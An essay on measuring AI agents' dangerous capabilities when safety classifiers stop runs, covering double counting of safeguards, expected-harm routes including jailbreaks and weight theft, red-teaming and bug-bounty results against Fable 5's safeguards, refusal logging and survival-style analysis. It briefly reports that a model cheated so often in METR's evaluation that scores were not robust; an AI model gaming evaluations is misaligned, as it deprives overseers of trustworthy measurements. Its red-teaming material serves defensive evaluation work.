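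Suppose an agent succeeds at a dangerous task in 60% of attempts without safety classifiers and 3% with them. Its developer tests only the deployed system, measures 3%, and concludes that the agent lacks the capability. In the risk assessment, the developer then lists the classifiers as a mitigation that cuts the success rate by a factor of 20, which lowers the estimate to 0.15%. But the 3% already includes the classifiers' effect, so the developer has counted that effect twice.

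In general, if the unsafeguarded success rate is *u* and the safeguards multiply it by *b*, the true rate for an ordinary user is *ub*. Counting the safeguards twice gives *ub*², which is too low by a factor of 1/*b*, so the error grows as the safeguards improve. A developer who then believes the model is harmless may protect its weights poorly or remove the classifiers as unnecessary. Removing them would return the success rate to 60%.

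Readers can make the same mistake when a company publishes only results from tests run with safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 gave only such results. A low score for dangerous ability could then mean a weak model or an effective safeguard, which call for different precautions.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift (extra help) on cyber tasks over its fallback, Opus 4.8. That is a fair claim about users who do not get past the classifiers. To judge how dangerous the model was, Anthropic used the results of Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. If it had instead used the no-uplift finding to put the model in a lower risk tier, and then cited the classifiers as a further protection, it would have counted the classifiers twice.

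The opposite error is to treat a score measured without safeguards as the risk from public access. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, it succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. That success rate doesn't apply to Fable 5 subscribers, because Fable 5's classifiers normally stop such work. The test also left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates its processes, so even someone with stolen weights would do worse against the real browser.

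### Adding up the routes to harm

An evaluator can avoid both errors by estimating each route to harm separately and then adding them up:

Expected harm = Σ *N* × (*p* − *p*₀) × *S*

For each route, *N* is the expected number of attempts, *p* is the success rate with the model's help, *p*₀ is the success rate the same people would have without it, and *S* is the average severity of a success. The safeguards enter the calculation only through *p*, which is set separately for each route.

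The *p*₀ term matters because some attackers would succeed without the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure is the ratio of people's performance with the AI to their performance without it. A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but the sum uses the difference between the two. Increases in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second adds a hundred times as many successes.

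The gain also shrinks as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks includes an example of a jailbroken model that can find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The gain would have been large in December 2021, when the example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output would score zero.

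This example uses invented numbers for one year and one type of attack. People succeed in 2% of attempts without the model. With its help, they succeed in 60% if there are no safeguards, 3% if they use the public product openly, and 5% if they try to defeat its safeguards. Thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights and would then make 1,000 attempts, which gives 20 expected attempts. Severity is in arbitrary units.

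| Route | Expected attempts | Gain in success rate | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product, used openly | 1,000 | 1 point | 1 | 10 |
| Public product, under attack | 200 | 3 points | 2 | 12 |
| Misuse of trusted access | 5 | 58 points | 2 | 5.8 |
| Stolen weights | 20 | 58 points | 5 | 58 |
| Total | | | | 85.8 |

About three quarters of the total comes from trusted access and theft, which both depend on the unsafeguarded capability. A developer who counted the safeguards twice would use 3% as the model's capability on those two routes. On the public routes, crediting the safeguards again would push success below the 2% people achieve alone, so the gain would appear to be zero. The total would be 1.1, nearly 80 times too low. Applying the 60% figure to every route would give 875.8, about ten times too high.

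Changing one assumption at a time shows when each quantity dominates.

| Change | Used openly | Under attack | Trusted access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 5.8 | **58** |
| Chance of theft falls to 0.2% | 10 | **12** | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Ten times as many open attempts | **100** | 12 | 5.8 | 58 |
| A jailbreak raises success under attack to 40% | 10 | **152** | 5.8 | 58 |
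| Safeguards remove all gain from the public product | 0 | 0 | 5.8 | **58** |

With the original numbers, theft adds more to the total than attacks on the public product do whenever the chance of theft is above about 0.4%. Better classifiers cannot bring the total below 63.8, and past a certain point the developer would do more good by spending on weight security. If the weights are already very secure, the outcome under attack matters most. The safeguarded outcome matters most only when very many people make careless attempts and the system still gives them a little help.

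The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but people will make more attempts if a method works and is easy to find. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this by scoring not only the gain in capability but also how many kinds of task a jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. A published jailbreak could therefore raise both *N* and *p*. Expected harm also averages a small chance of disaster with many minor incidents, so a government worried mainly about disasters may want to see the theft route separately.

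### How well Fable 5's safeguards held

The outcome under attack is the hardest of the three quantities to express as a single number, because it depends on who is attacking and for how long. Before the June launch, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to get dangerous cyber work past Fable 5's safeguards. They distinguished task-specific jailbreaks, which work for one task, from universal ones, which unlock most or all cyber tasks.

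| Tester | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions within hours; some steps of longer tasks after about two more days |
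| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox attack and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No success in about 20 hours on a ransomware task |

These are good results for the safeguards, especially the drop from 57% to 5%. But the 5% should not be used directly as the success rate for serious attacks. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. The test therefore measures how often the safeguards let work through. The harm also depends on what the model can do when they don't stop it, and Fable 5's underlying model is far stronger than Opus 4.8 on hard tasks.

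Multiplying the two, which gives 5% of the unsafeguarded success rate as the outcome under attack, assumes that the safeguards let easy and hard tasks through equally often. In the public bounty, both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. If that pattern is general, the tasks that get through are less dangerous than average. This is the same dependence between stops and outcomes that causes informative censoring.

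Counting attempts can also mislead, because attackers learn from their failures and can reuse a jailbreak once they find one. Inferring from zero successes in the 2,000 private submissions that the true rate was probably below 0.15% assumes that the submissions were independent. In the invented example, suppose a jailbreak raises success under attack from 5% to 40%, and the developer takes a tenth of the year to fix it. If attempts are spread evenly, the average for the year is 8.5%, and the expected harm from this route rises from 12 to 26. How long the safeguards hold and how fast the developer repairs them are more informative than the share of failed attempts.

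Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. The UK institute's results on long tasks roughly fit that expectation. The institute needed only hours to get harmful answers to single questions. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests. Because results can differ this much between attackers, a figure for the outcome under attack needs to come with a description of the attacker's skill, time and tools.

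The tests also had limits that favoured the safeguards. Bounty participants had no API access, so they could not run heavily automated attacks, and the UK institute called its findings interim. The results also predate the classifier Anthropic added before Fable 5's return in July.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement starting in August 2026.

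The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, calls for measuring both the unsafeguarded capability and the outcome under attack. Companies that sign must define their risk tiers by what models can do. They must give their evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower capability estimates. If a company relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, it must test that safeguard under attack.

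Signatories then report to the EU's AI Office, comparing the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model's abilities fully drawn out. This should expose double counting, because a company that had tested only the safeguarded system would have no estimate of the second risk. The required safety margin must also allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability and for safeguards that attackers bypass.

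The Code is less clear about models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A company can skip some duties for such a model, including independent external evaluation. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, and the Code treats each version of a model separately in these comparisons. Fable 5 with its fallback on might meet that condition against Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, even though its underlying model is much stronger. Other conditions should prevent this abuse, since the benchmarks must follow the Code's general rules on evaluation and there must be no known difference in capability that would materially increase the risk. An explicit requirement to switch the classifiers off would be simpler.

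The Code's security rules exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That comparison makes sense only for capabilities without safeguards, since people who download a model can strip out its safeguards.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Anthropic, it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but gives them flexibility in how they implement safety measures. Anthropic says the law also includes a duty concerning catastrophic risk from internally deployed models, and financial penalties for companies that don't follow their frameworks. A company's own commitments therefore largely determine which of the three quantities it has to measure.

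Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its commitment under SB 53, divides cyber risk into two tiers by capability. Under the framework, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help but still needs people to carry out large operations, while a Tier 2 model can run complete operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but judged its results strong enough to add classifiers before general release. As in the table above, capability without safeguards determined the tier, and the robustness tests supported the release.

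Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. For chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4 recommends that developers make a strong argument covering both use of their products and theft of their weights. Product use and weight theft are different routes in the sum, and each needs its own success rate. The policy also requires regular Risk Reports on the risk that remains after mitigations. Anthropic needs every term in the sum to write these reports, including the unsafeguarded capability.

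OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. According to a 2026 comparison by the software vendor Future AGI, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. A model's level has to reflect what it can do without safeguards. If the level were based on a score measured with safeguards on, adding a classifier could move a model below High and remove the requirement for the classifier.

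Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The same Future AGI comparison dates version 3.0 to April 2026 and describes new Tracked Capability Levels, meant to give earlier warning. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which predates that version, describes a pre-deployment review of the safety case (the company's argument that a model is safe enough). Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the listed critical levels, but it had reached an alert threshold for cyber uplift. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on mitigations. A score measured with safeguards on could have delayed that alert, leaving the company less time to prepare.

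### Which score to publish

Anthropic reported only safeguards-off results for its cyber capability tests, calling them "most relevant to our risk assessment". The table supports this choice for decisions about thresholds, weight theft and partners who have the cyber classifiers off. Safeguards-off results are not enough for a decision about general release, and Anthropic also relied on the robustness tests for that decision. The results are of little use to a buyer because they do not describe the product on sale.

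The choice may hardly matter outside the areas that the new classifiers cover. Anthropic published results for both configurations on harmful requests across 16 policy areas, sent through the API without extra instructions. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of these requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margins of error.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, argues that evaluators should report how much ability users actually receive. That is the right measure for purchasing decisions. The article also objects that the public cannot reach the safeguards-off model, but this objection does not apply to the risk of theft, because a thief would have the weights. Its other objection is that scores measured with classifiers on can change, since Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. That is a good reason to track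 progress with safeguards-off scores, even though the article expresses doubt about their value.

Bowen and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, want companies to publish results from before and after mitigation. They demonstrate this with four older models. They used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters as a stand-in for ability without safeguards. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

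OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with less than 15%. Someone who measured only chemistry knowledge would rate the two models equally risky, while someone who measured only compliance would see little difference between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied less than 15% of the time but scored lower on chemistry. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 appears safe to offer through an API if OpenAI keeps its weights secure. They set their cut-offs arbitrarily and present the exercise only as a demonstration.

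Their proposal fits the table best, because no single score serves every decision. Its weakness is that "after mitigation" covers two quantities, which can differ widely. Bowen and colleagues want these tests to include attacks on the safeguards, but a buyer needs results from ordinary use. Fable 5 could fail nearly all of a security firm's legitimate requests even if a skilled attacker could get past its safeguards in a week. A company that publishes one post-mitigation figure should therefore state which kind of user it describes.

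Publishing detailed robustness results can also help attackers choose where to start. Under the EU Code, companies send the full report to the AI Office and may remove sensitive details from any public summary. Bowen and colleagues suggest telling the public, at minimum, whether a model exceeds thresholds set in advance, and they want government institutes to have access to the unmitigated model to check such claims. Disclosing only the threshold result would be enough to show that a model needs protection, but outside researchers could not use it to estimate the theft route or follow progress between thresholds.

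## Recording stops and testing whether they depend on capability

An evaluator can estimate these quantities only if the logs show which runs a safeguard stopped, and ordinary logs often don't. *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026), a post by MemClaw, which sells memory software for AI agents, gives a small example. Four models answered 80 questions and graded each other's answers. Four of Fable 5's answers came back empty, although the API had marked the requests as successful. The other models gave the blanks about 1 out of 10, and Fable 5 finished third with an average of 8.38. MemClaw estimates that Fable 5 would have averaged about 8.77 without the blanks, ahead of the winner's 8.52.

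MemClaw attributes the empty answers to safety classifiers, which is probably right, since the four questions on which the graders disagreed most were all textbook biology, such as how vaccines work. But an empty answer alone doesn't prove this, because Claude sometimes returns an empty response when it treats its turn as finished, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*. The API's `stop_reason` field is "refusal" after a classifier block and "end_turn" when the model finishes by itself.

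### What to record for each run

When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a normal response with status code 200, which means success. Monitoring that counts only errors therefore misses these blocks, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out. Batch jobs also label refused requests "succeeded". The response includes a stop reason and usually a category: cyber, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, or general harms.

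For every run, an evaluator should keep the following.

| What to record | Where to find it with Anthropic's models |
|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard stopped the run | `stop_reason` |
| Turn and token of the stop | The evaluator's own turn count, and output tokens in `usage` |
| Classifier category | `stop_details.category` |
| Which model acted in each later turn | `usage.iterations` |
| Progress before the stop | Streamed output and a saved copy of the test environment |
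| Retries and deleted messages | The log of the software that runs the agent |
| Version of the safeguards | Date and time of the run |

The date shows, for example, whether a biology run came before or after Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks in August. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that work such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits after that change.

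Turns run by a fallback model are easy to undercount. The API inserts a marker where one model hands over to another, but not in later turns that go straight to the fallback model. If Fable 5 hands over at turn 27 of a 100-turn run, a search for markers may find only one of the fallback model's 74 turns. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) recommends counting from `usage.iterations`, which lists every model that attempted the turn. It also notes that when several agents work together, only the one that receives the refusal moves to the fallback, so the log has to identify the agent.

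Claude Code writes refusals to a separate log event, `api_refusal`. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* lists several traps:

- The event leaves out the category unless the evaluator switches on detailed tool logging.
- It never gives a category for a refusal that a fallback model has already handled.
- It doesn't recognise "general harms", so those refusals look uncategorised.
- If the fallback model refuses too, one turn produces two events.

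An evaluator should therefore count stopped runs rather than refusal events. Anthropic now lists the missing categories in the API's handover marker, but *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for Inspect, describes them as unavailable after a successful fallback, so the raw responses are worth checking.

The agent's progress before the stop is the easiest item to lose. If a classifier interrupts an answer that the evaluator isn't streaming, the API drops the partial text when the fallback model takes over, though it still reports how many tokens the first model wrote. Streaming preserves the text. If the evaluator saves a copy of the test environment after each turn, a grader can give credit for milestones later.

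The software that runs the agent can also hide a stop. By default, Inspect passes a refused run on for scoring, where it typically gets a zero that looks like any other failure. The `fail_on_refusal` option raises an error instead, but the first refusal then ends the whole evaluation unless the evaluator also changes the error settings. Some of Inspect's agents retry after a refusal, and one retries three times by default. Other software may delete the flagged message and let the same model continue without that part of its history. Either a retry or a deletion can lead to a success that the evaluator would not otherwise have seen.

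### Refusals that appear only in the transcript

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about refusals that the model itself writes. *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as ordinary text, but Bricken and colleagues wrote in June that such refusals also return the "refusal" stop reason. Evaluators should assume some of them will appear only in the transcript.

An earlier review by UK AISI shows how many runs this can affect. The institute gave nine models 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each, and analysed all 6,390 transcripts. The models, which it anonymised, were released between February 2024 and May 2025. For a model it called B4, about 30% of transcripts ran to around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the agent's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 had typically submitted as answers, so their length was not evidence of persistence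 at the task. Over 710 attempts, B4 used the submission tool 60,000 times. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted.

The reviewers first read a sample of failed runs. They then plotted transcript lengths, counted tool calls, searched for telltale phrases, and had a language model label messages in a subset of runs. The methods sometimes gave conflicting results. For a newer model, B5, the phrase search found a usage-policy flag in 31% of transcripts, but the language model labeled almost no messages as refusals on the tasks it covered.

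Several models also gave up partway, declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. UK AISI calls these soft refusals. They are hard to classify because an agent that quits when it is stuck has failed, but one that is refusing might have been able to continue.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list refusals scored as failures as one reason benchmarks underestimate agents. They recommend writing a rubric for the behaviour of interest and checking the labels it produces against human judgements, preferably on transcripts not used to write the rubric. The API already labels classifier blocks, so the rubric and checks are needed mainly for refusals the model writes and for judging a run's progress.

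In their case study of τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. To find suspect tasks, they looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed or that more capable agents failed more often. The same search could expose safeguards that stop more capable agents more often.

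### When a safeguard leaves no trace

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that would not have shown up in any log. When the safeguard detected work on frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips, Fable 5 kept answering but less effectively. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and light additional training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not plan to tell the users concerned.

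AI researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". On June 11, Anthropic replaced the description in the system card.

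The original safeguard caused measurement error, not censoring. Unlike a censored run, a weakened run has an outcome, but it belongs to a weaker agent. Suppose the agent normally succeeds with probability *p*, a hidden safeguard affects a share *q* of runs, and the success rate in those runs is *p*′. The evaluator then measures

*p* − *q*(*p* − *p*′).

With *p* = 60%, *p*′ = 30% and half the runs affected (*q* = 0.5), the score is 45%. More runs would make the evaluator more confident in this score without correcting the error. Methods for stopped runs can't correct it either, because they require knowing which runs the safeguard affected. The value of *q* would have been tiny on ordinary coding tasks, but it could have been close to 1 on a benchmark about training language models.

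Reading the answers may not reveal the intervention either. A commenter on the essay reported a visible switch to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work was good enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. The reliable check is to run the same tasks with the intervention on and off, which only the developer can do. The essay's author suggests a plausible reason for hiding a safeguard, which is that attackers can use each visible flag as feedback when refining a jailbreak. But a hidden safeguard makes every score in its area untrustworthy, so an evaluator should ask the developer to confirm in writing that no safeguard changes the model's output without notice.

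### Stop rates by kind of task

Once the stops are recorded, the evaluator can test whether they are related to something that also predicts success. If they are, the evaluator can't simply drop the stopped runs. No test can prove that the stops aren't informative, because that would require the missing outcomes of the stopped runs.

The easiest test compares stop rates across kinds of task. LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, published such a comparison for Fable 5.1 when the model came out in September 2026. The company ran 10,552 attempts on its benchmarks for biological data analysis, drug development and biosecurity. Fable 5.1 refused every long-horizon (many-step) task and nearly all the biosecurity and drug development tasks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered only 7 of 100.

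Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens, such as how viruses evade immunity. It also refused some less obviously dangerous tasks, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to drugs. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it would count genetic differences if it didn't have to interpret them.

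These stops are clearly not random, but that alone doesn't show that they depend on capability. If Fable 5.1 would have solved pathogen tasks as often as zebrafish tasks, losing the pathogen tasks would not bias its overall score. Checking this requires success rates for both groups, but almost no pathogen runs were completed, so the rates can't be compared. Even seven completed tasks would give a very imprecise estimate. If an agent solved four, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from 18% to 90%.

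If enough runs finish in every category, the evaluator can estimate the success rate in each and weight the categories by their share of the benchmark. This corrects for a classifier that stops runs in some categories more often than in others. It doesn't help if the classifier stops the runs that are going best within a category.

Refusal rates also varied with the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. LatchBio used two harnesses, Pi and Claude Code. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code, and it refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested. Opus 5, by contrast, refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

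LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. The subject of the tasks can't account for it, since the benchmark was the same. The harness may change what text the classifier receives, how the agent works, or both. Evaluators therefore shouldn't apply a stop rate measured on one combination of model, harness and benchmark to another. The difference can also help them estimate what the agent can do, because the classifier may stop some tasks in one harness but not in the other.

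### The hazard of a stop

A stop rate for whole runs doesn't show when the stops happen. For that, statisticians use the hazard, which here is the chance that a classifier stops a run in a given turn if the run has lasted that long:

*h*(*t*) = Pr(stop in turn *t* | still running at the start of turn *t*)

The estimate is *d*(*t*) / *n*(*t*), where *n*(*t*) is the number of runs still going at the start of turn *t* and *d*(*t*) is the number stopped during that turn. With few runs, it helps to group turns and divide each group's total stops by its total turns played. The life table below sets this out for 200 invented runs on a hacking benchmark.

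| Turns | Running at start | Stopped | Finished unaided | Turns played | Stops per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 200 | 4 | 6 | 1,950 | 0.2 |
| 11–20 | 190 | 8 | 12 | 1,800 | 0.4 |
| 21–30 | 170 | 60 | 10 | 1,350 | 4.4 |
| 31–40 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 800 | 2.5 |

If the classifier fired at random, every row would show about 1.6 stops per 100 turns. Instead, the hazard rises tenfold after turn 20, which random firing explains poorly. The rise may occur because agents have finished searching for a vulnerability and started to attack. But the table doesn't prove that progress caused it, since a longer transcript also contains more text that might set off a classifier.

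A falling hazard can be misleading too. Suppose a classifier stops half the tasks at a constant 10% per turn and the other half at 1%. The overall hazard is 5.5% in the first turn and 2.2% by turn 21, although nothing has changed for any individual task, because most of the higher-risk runs have already been stopped. Separate life tables for each category reduce this problem. A flat hazard doesn't show that stops are harmless either, because a classifier could stop one run in 50 every turn and always stop the one closest to success.

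LatchBio's timing data suggest that two processes produce refusals. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals were almost instant, which LatchBio attributes to a classifier that screens the prompt. Those stops can depend on the task but not on how well the agent was doing, since the agent hadn't started. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after the analysis had begun. The median run among these had executed four shell commands and produced about 1,900 output tokens, so the agent's work could have influenced the classifier. Calculating the hazard would also require the number of runs that got past each command without a refusal.

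### Progress before the stop

A more direct test compares the progress of stopped and unstopped runs at the same turn and, if possible, on the same task. Comparing final progress would be unfair because unstopped runs had more time.

In the life table, 170 runs reached turn 21. Suppose 70 of them had already found a vulnerability and 100 had not. Over the next ten turns, the classifier stops 50 of the 70 (71%) and 10 of the 100 (10%). If runs that have found a vulnerability are more likely to succeed, dropping the stopped runs will understate the agent's ability.

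Kirgis and colleagues recommend much the same calculation for any behaviour found in logs. They first count how often it occurs in successful and failed runs, then compute a risk ratio with statistical controls for differences such as task and model. Stopped runs have no final outcome, so the evaluator has to use progress instead. Kirgis and colleagues also advise against causal claims without an experiment. In the example, the 70 advanced runs might be on tasks whose wording sets off the classifier and whose vulnerabilities are easy to find. Several attempts at each task, like UK AISI's ten, would let the evaluator compare runs on the same task.

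Milestones are also coarse. Two runs may both have found a vulnerability while only one has a workable plan for exploiting it. It is reassuring if stopped and unstopped runs reach similar milestones, but this can't rule out differences that the milestones miss or progress made in the interrupted turn.

LatchBio reports that 40% of the runs that ended in a mid-analysis refusal had opened a .h5ad file, a common format for data on individual cells. It takes this as a sign that the model was looking at the raw data before the run ended. To link the files to the refusals, one would also need to know what share of the runs that weren't stopped had opened one. If that share were also 40%, opening such a file would be unrelated to the risk of a stop.

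### A reference model that no classifier stops

The evaluator can also run a second model without these classifiers on every task. Suppose this model solves 45% of the tasks where the classifiers never stopped the tested agent and 20% of the tasks where they did. The stopped tasks are then probably harder, and dropping them would overstate the tested agent's ability. The second model could be an older one or one with downloadable weights, provided it rarely refuses tasks.

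This test measures task difficulty, so it can't show whether the classifier stops better runs more often on a given task. Tasks that are hard for the reference may be easy for a stronger agent. If the reference fails nearly everything, its results won't distinguish the two groups.

The test requires results from one model, run without stops, on both flagged and unflagged tasks. Scores from a fallback model, such as those on SRE Bench, are a poor substitute because the fallback model runs only on the flagged tasks.

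LatchBio had results for Opus 5 on its benchmarks, but Opus 5 also refused some tasks. LatchBio found a numerical comparison with Fable 5.1 "quite difficult" because few tasks remained and they differed in difficulty, so it compared the two models' reasoning on individual tasks instead. In one task, several tools gave different counts of DNA deletions. Fable 5.1 counted only those that at least two tools had found, while Opus 5 combined all the lists and greatly overcounted. In another, Fable 5.1 correctly allowed for mitochondrial DNA being haploid (present as a single set, not in pairs) when calculating how common a mutation was, and Opus 5 did not. These examples are good reasons to think that Fable 5.1 is the better analyst on work it is allowed to finish, but they are weak evidence about pathogens or long projects, where its safeguards left almost nothing to compare.

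## Measuring the agent with its safeguards off

If the developer switches the classifiers off, runs like the ones LatchBio lost on pathogens can finish. Every correction for stopped runs relies on an assumption about the missing outcomes, such as that stopped runs would have gone like similar completed ones. An evaluator who observes the outcomes doesn't need such an assumption, and can reduce the remaining random error by running more attempts.

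Direct measurement helps most where the classifiers fire most often. Fable 5's safeguards flagged all but three of the 410 ExploitBench episodes. If an evaluator could see only those three outcomes, and the agent had failed each time, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate would still run from 0 to 71%. The three episodes are also unlikely to be typical, because such a sensitive classifier didn't flag them, and no reweighting can make up for either problem.

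Even with safeguards off, a success is stronger evidence of what an agent can do than a failure is of what it can't. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a demonstrated capability as a lower bound on what the system can do. An agent that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better prompt, so switching the classifiers off removes only one of the possible reasons for a low score.

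### Two ways to remove safeguards

The simplest method is to switch off the classifiers and leave the weights unchanged. Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Mythos 5 this way. This tests the released weights, but the model keeps its refusal training.

The other method is to test a helpful-only version, which lacks that training. Anthropic used an early helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for expert red teaming in biology and chemistry, and for uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a task. It also used this version for automated tests on known biological weapons, because its ordinary models refuse some of those tasks. Those models did not refuse the automated tests on novel weapons or the rice fungus exercise, so Anthropic ran both on the final Mythos 5.

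| Version | Classifiers | Refusal training | Main use in Anthropic's June tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | Kept | Performance of the public product |
| Mythos 5 | Off | Kept | Cyber tests, automated tests on novel biological weapons |
| Helpful-only Mythos 5 | Off | Removed | Red teaming, uplift trials, automated tests on known biological weapons |

Readers need to check the configuration for each test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says at the start that all evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified, but its ExploitBench section says that production safety interventions are disabled, "as elsewhere in this card".

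### Who gets access

Only the developer of a closed model can switch off its classifiers, so outside evaluators need the developer's permission to test without them. Anthropic gives some evaluators versions with harmlessness training, others versions without it, and others both. Its outside red-teamers in biology included a panel from the consultancy Deloitte.

The UK AI Security Institute tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 (versions saved before training finished) on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in a series of linked steps. The model completed one range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. On a similar range with basic defences, it got as far as step 21 of 23. No classifier biased these results, but with only ten attempts on "The Last Ones", the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is 26% to 88%. The institute thought a larger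 token budget would probably have improved performance.

OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without guardrails. It also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. An evaluator can run the same tasks on both versions to measure how much the guardrails change the result. Even with this access, METR considers none of its figures for the model robust, because the model cheated so often.

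The access also required METR to work under a non-disclosure agreement and get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A developer can also run the tests itself and let outsiders check the results. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This protects against misreported scores without giving anyone else an unsafeguarded model. But because the outsiders cannot run the model themselves, they are less able to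 find out whether a different prompt or a new task would have revealed more ability.

### Letting the run continue while the classifier keeps a log

The best design runs the classifier in log-only mode, where it records every turn at which it would have stopped the run but lets the agent continue to the end of the task. A log-only run can show both the turn at which the agent succeeds, *T*, and the turn at which the classifier would stop it, *C*, while an ordinary safeguarded run shows only whichever comes first.

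Take 100 invented runs with a log-only classifier.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before any success | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Not flagged before success or the end of the run | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The agent's success rate without safeguards is 46%. If the system had blocked each run at its first flag, with no fallback, 10 runs would have succeeded, a rate of 10%. An evaluator who dropped the flagged runs would have reported 25% (10 of 40). The flagged runs succeeded 60% of the time, so this classifier tends to stop runs that would have succeeded, a pattern for which ordinary logs give only indirect evidence.

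The evaluator can also use such data to test correction methods. They hide everything after the first flag, apply a method, and compare its estimate with the known 46%. If the estimate is close, they have some reason to trust the method on similar tasks where the same classifier does stop runs.

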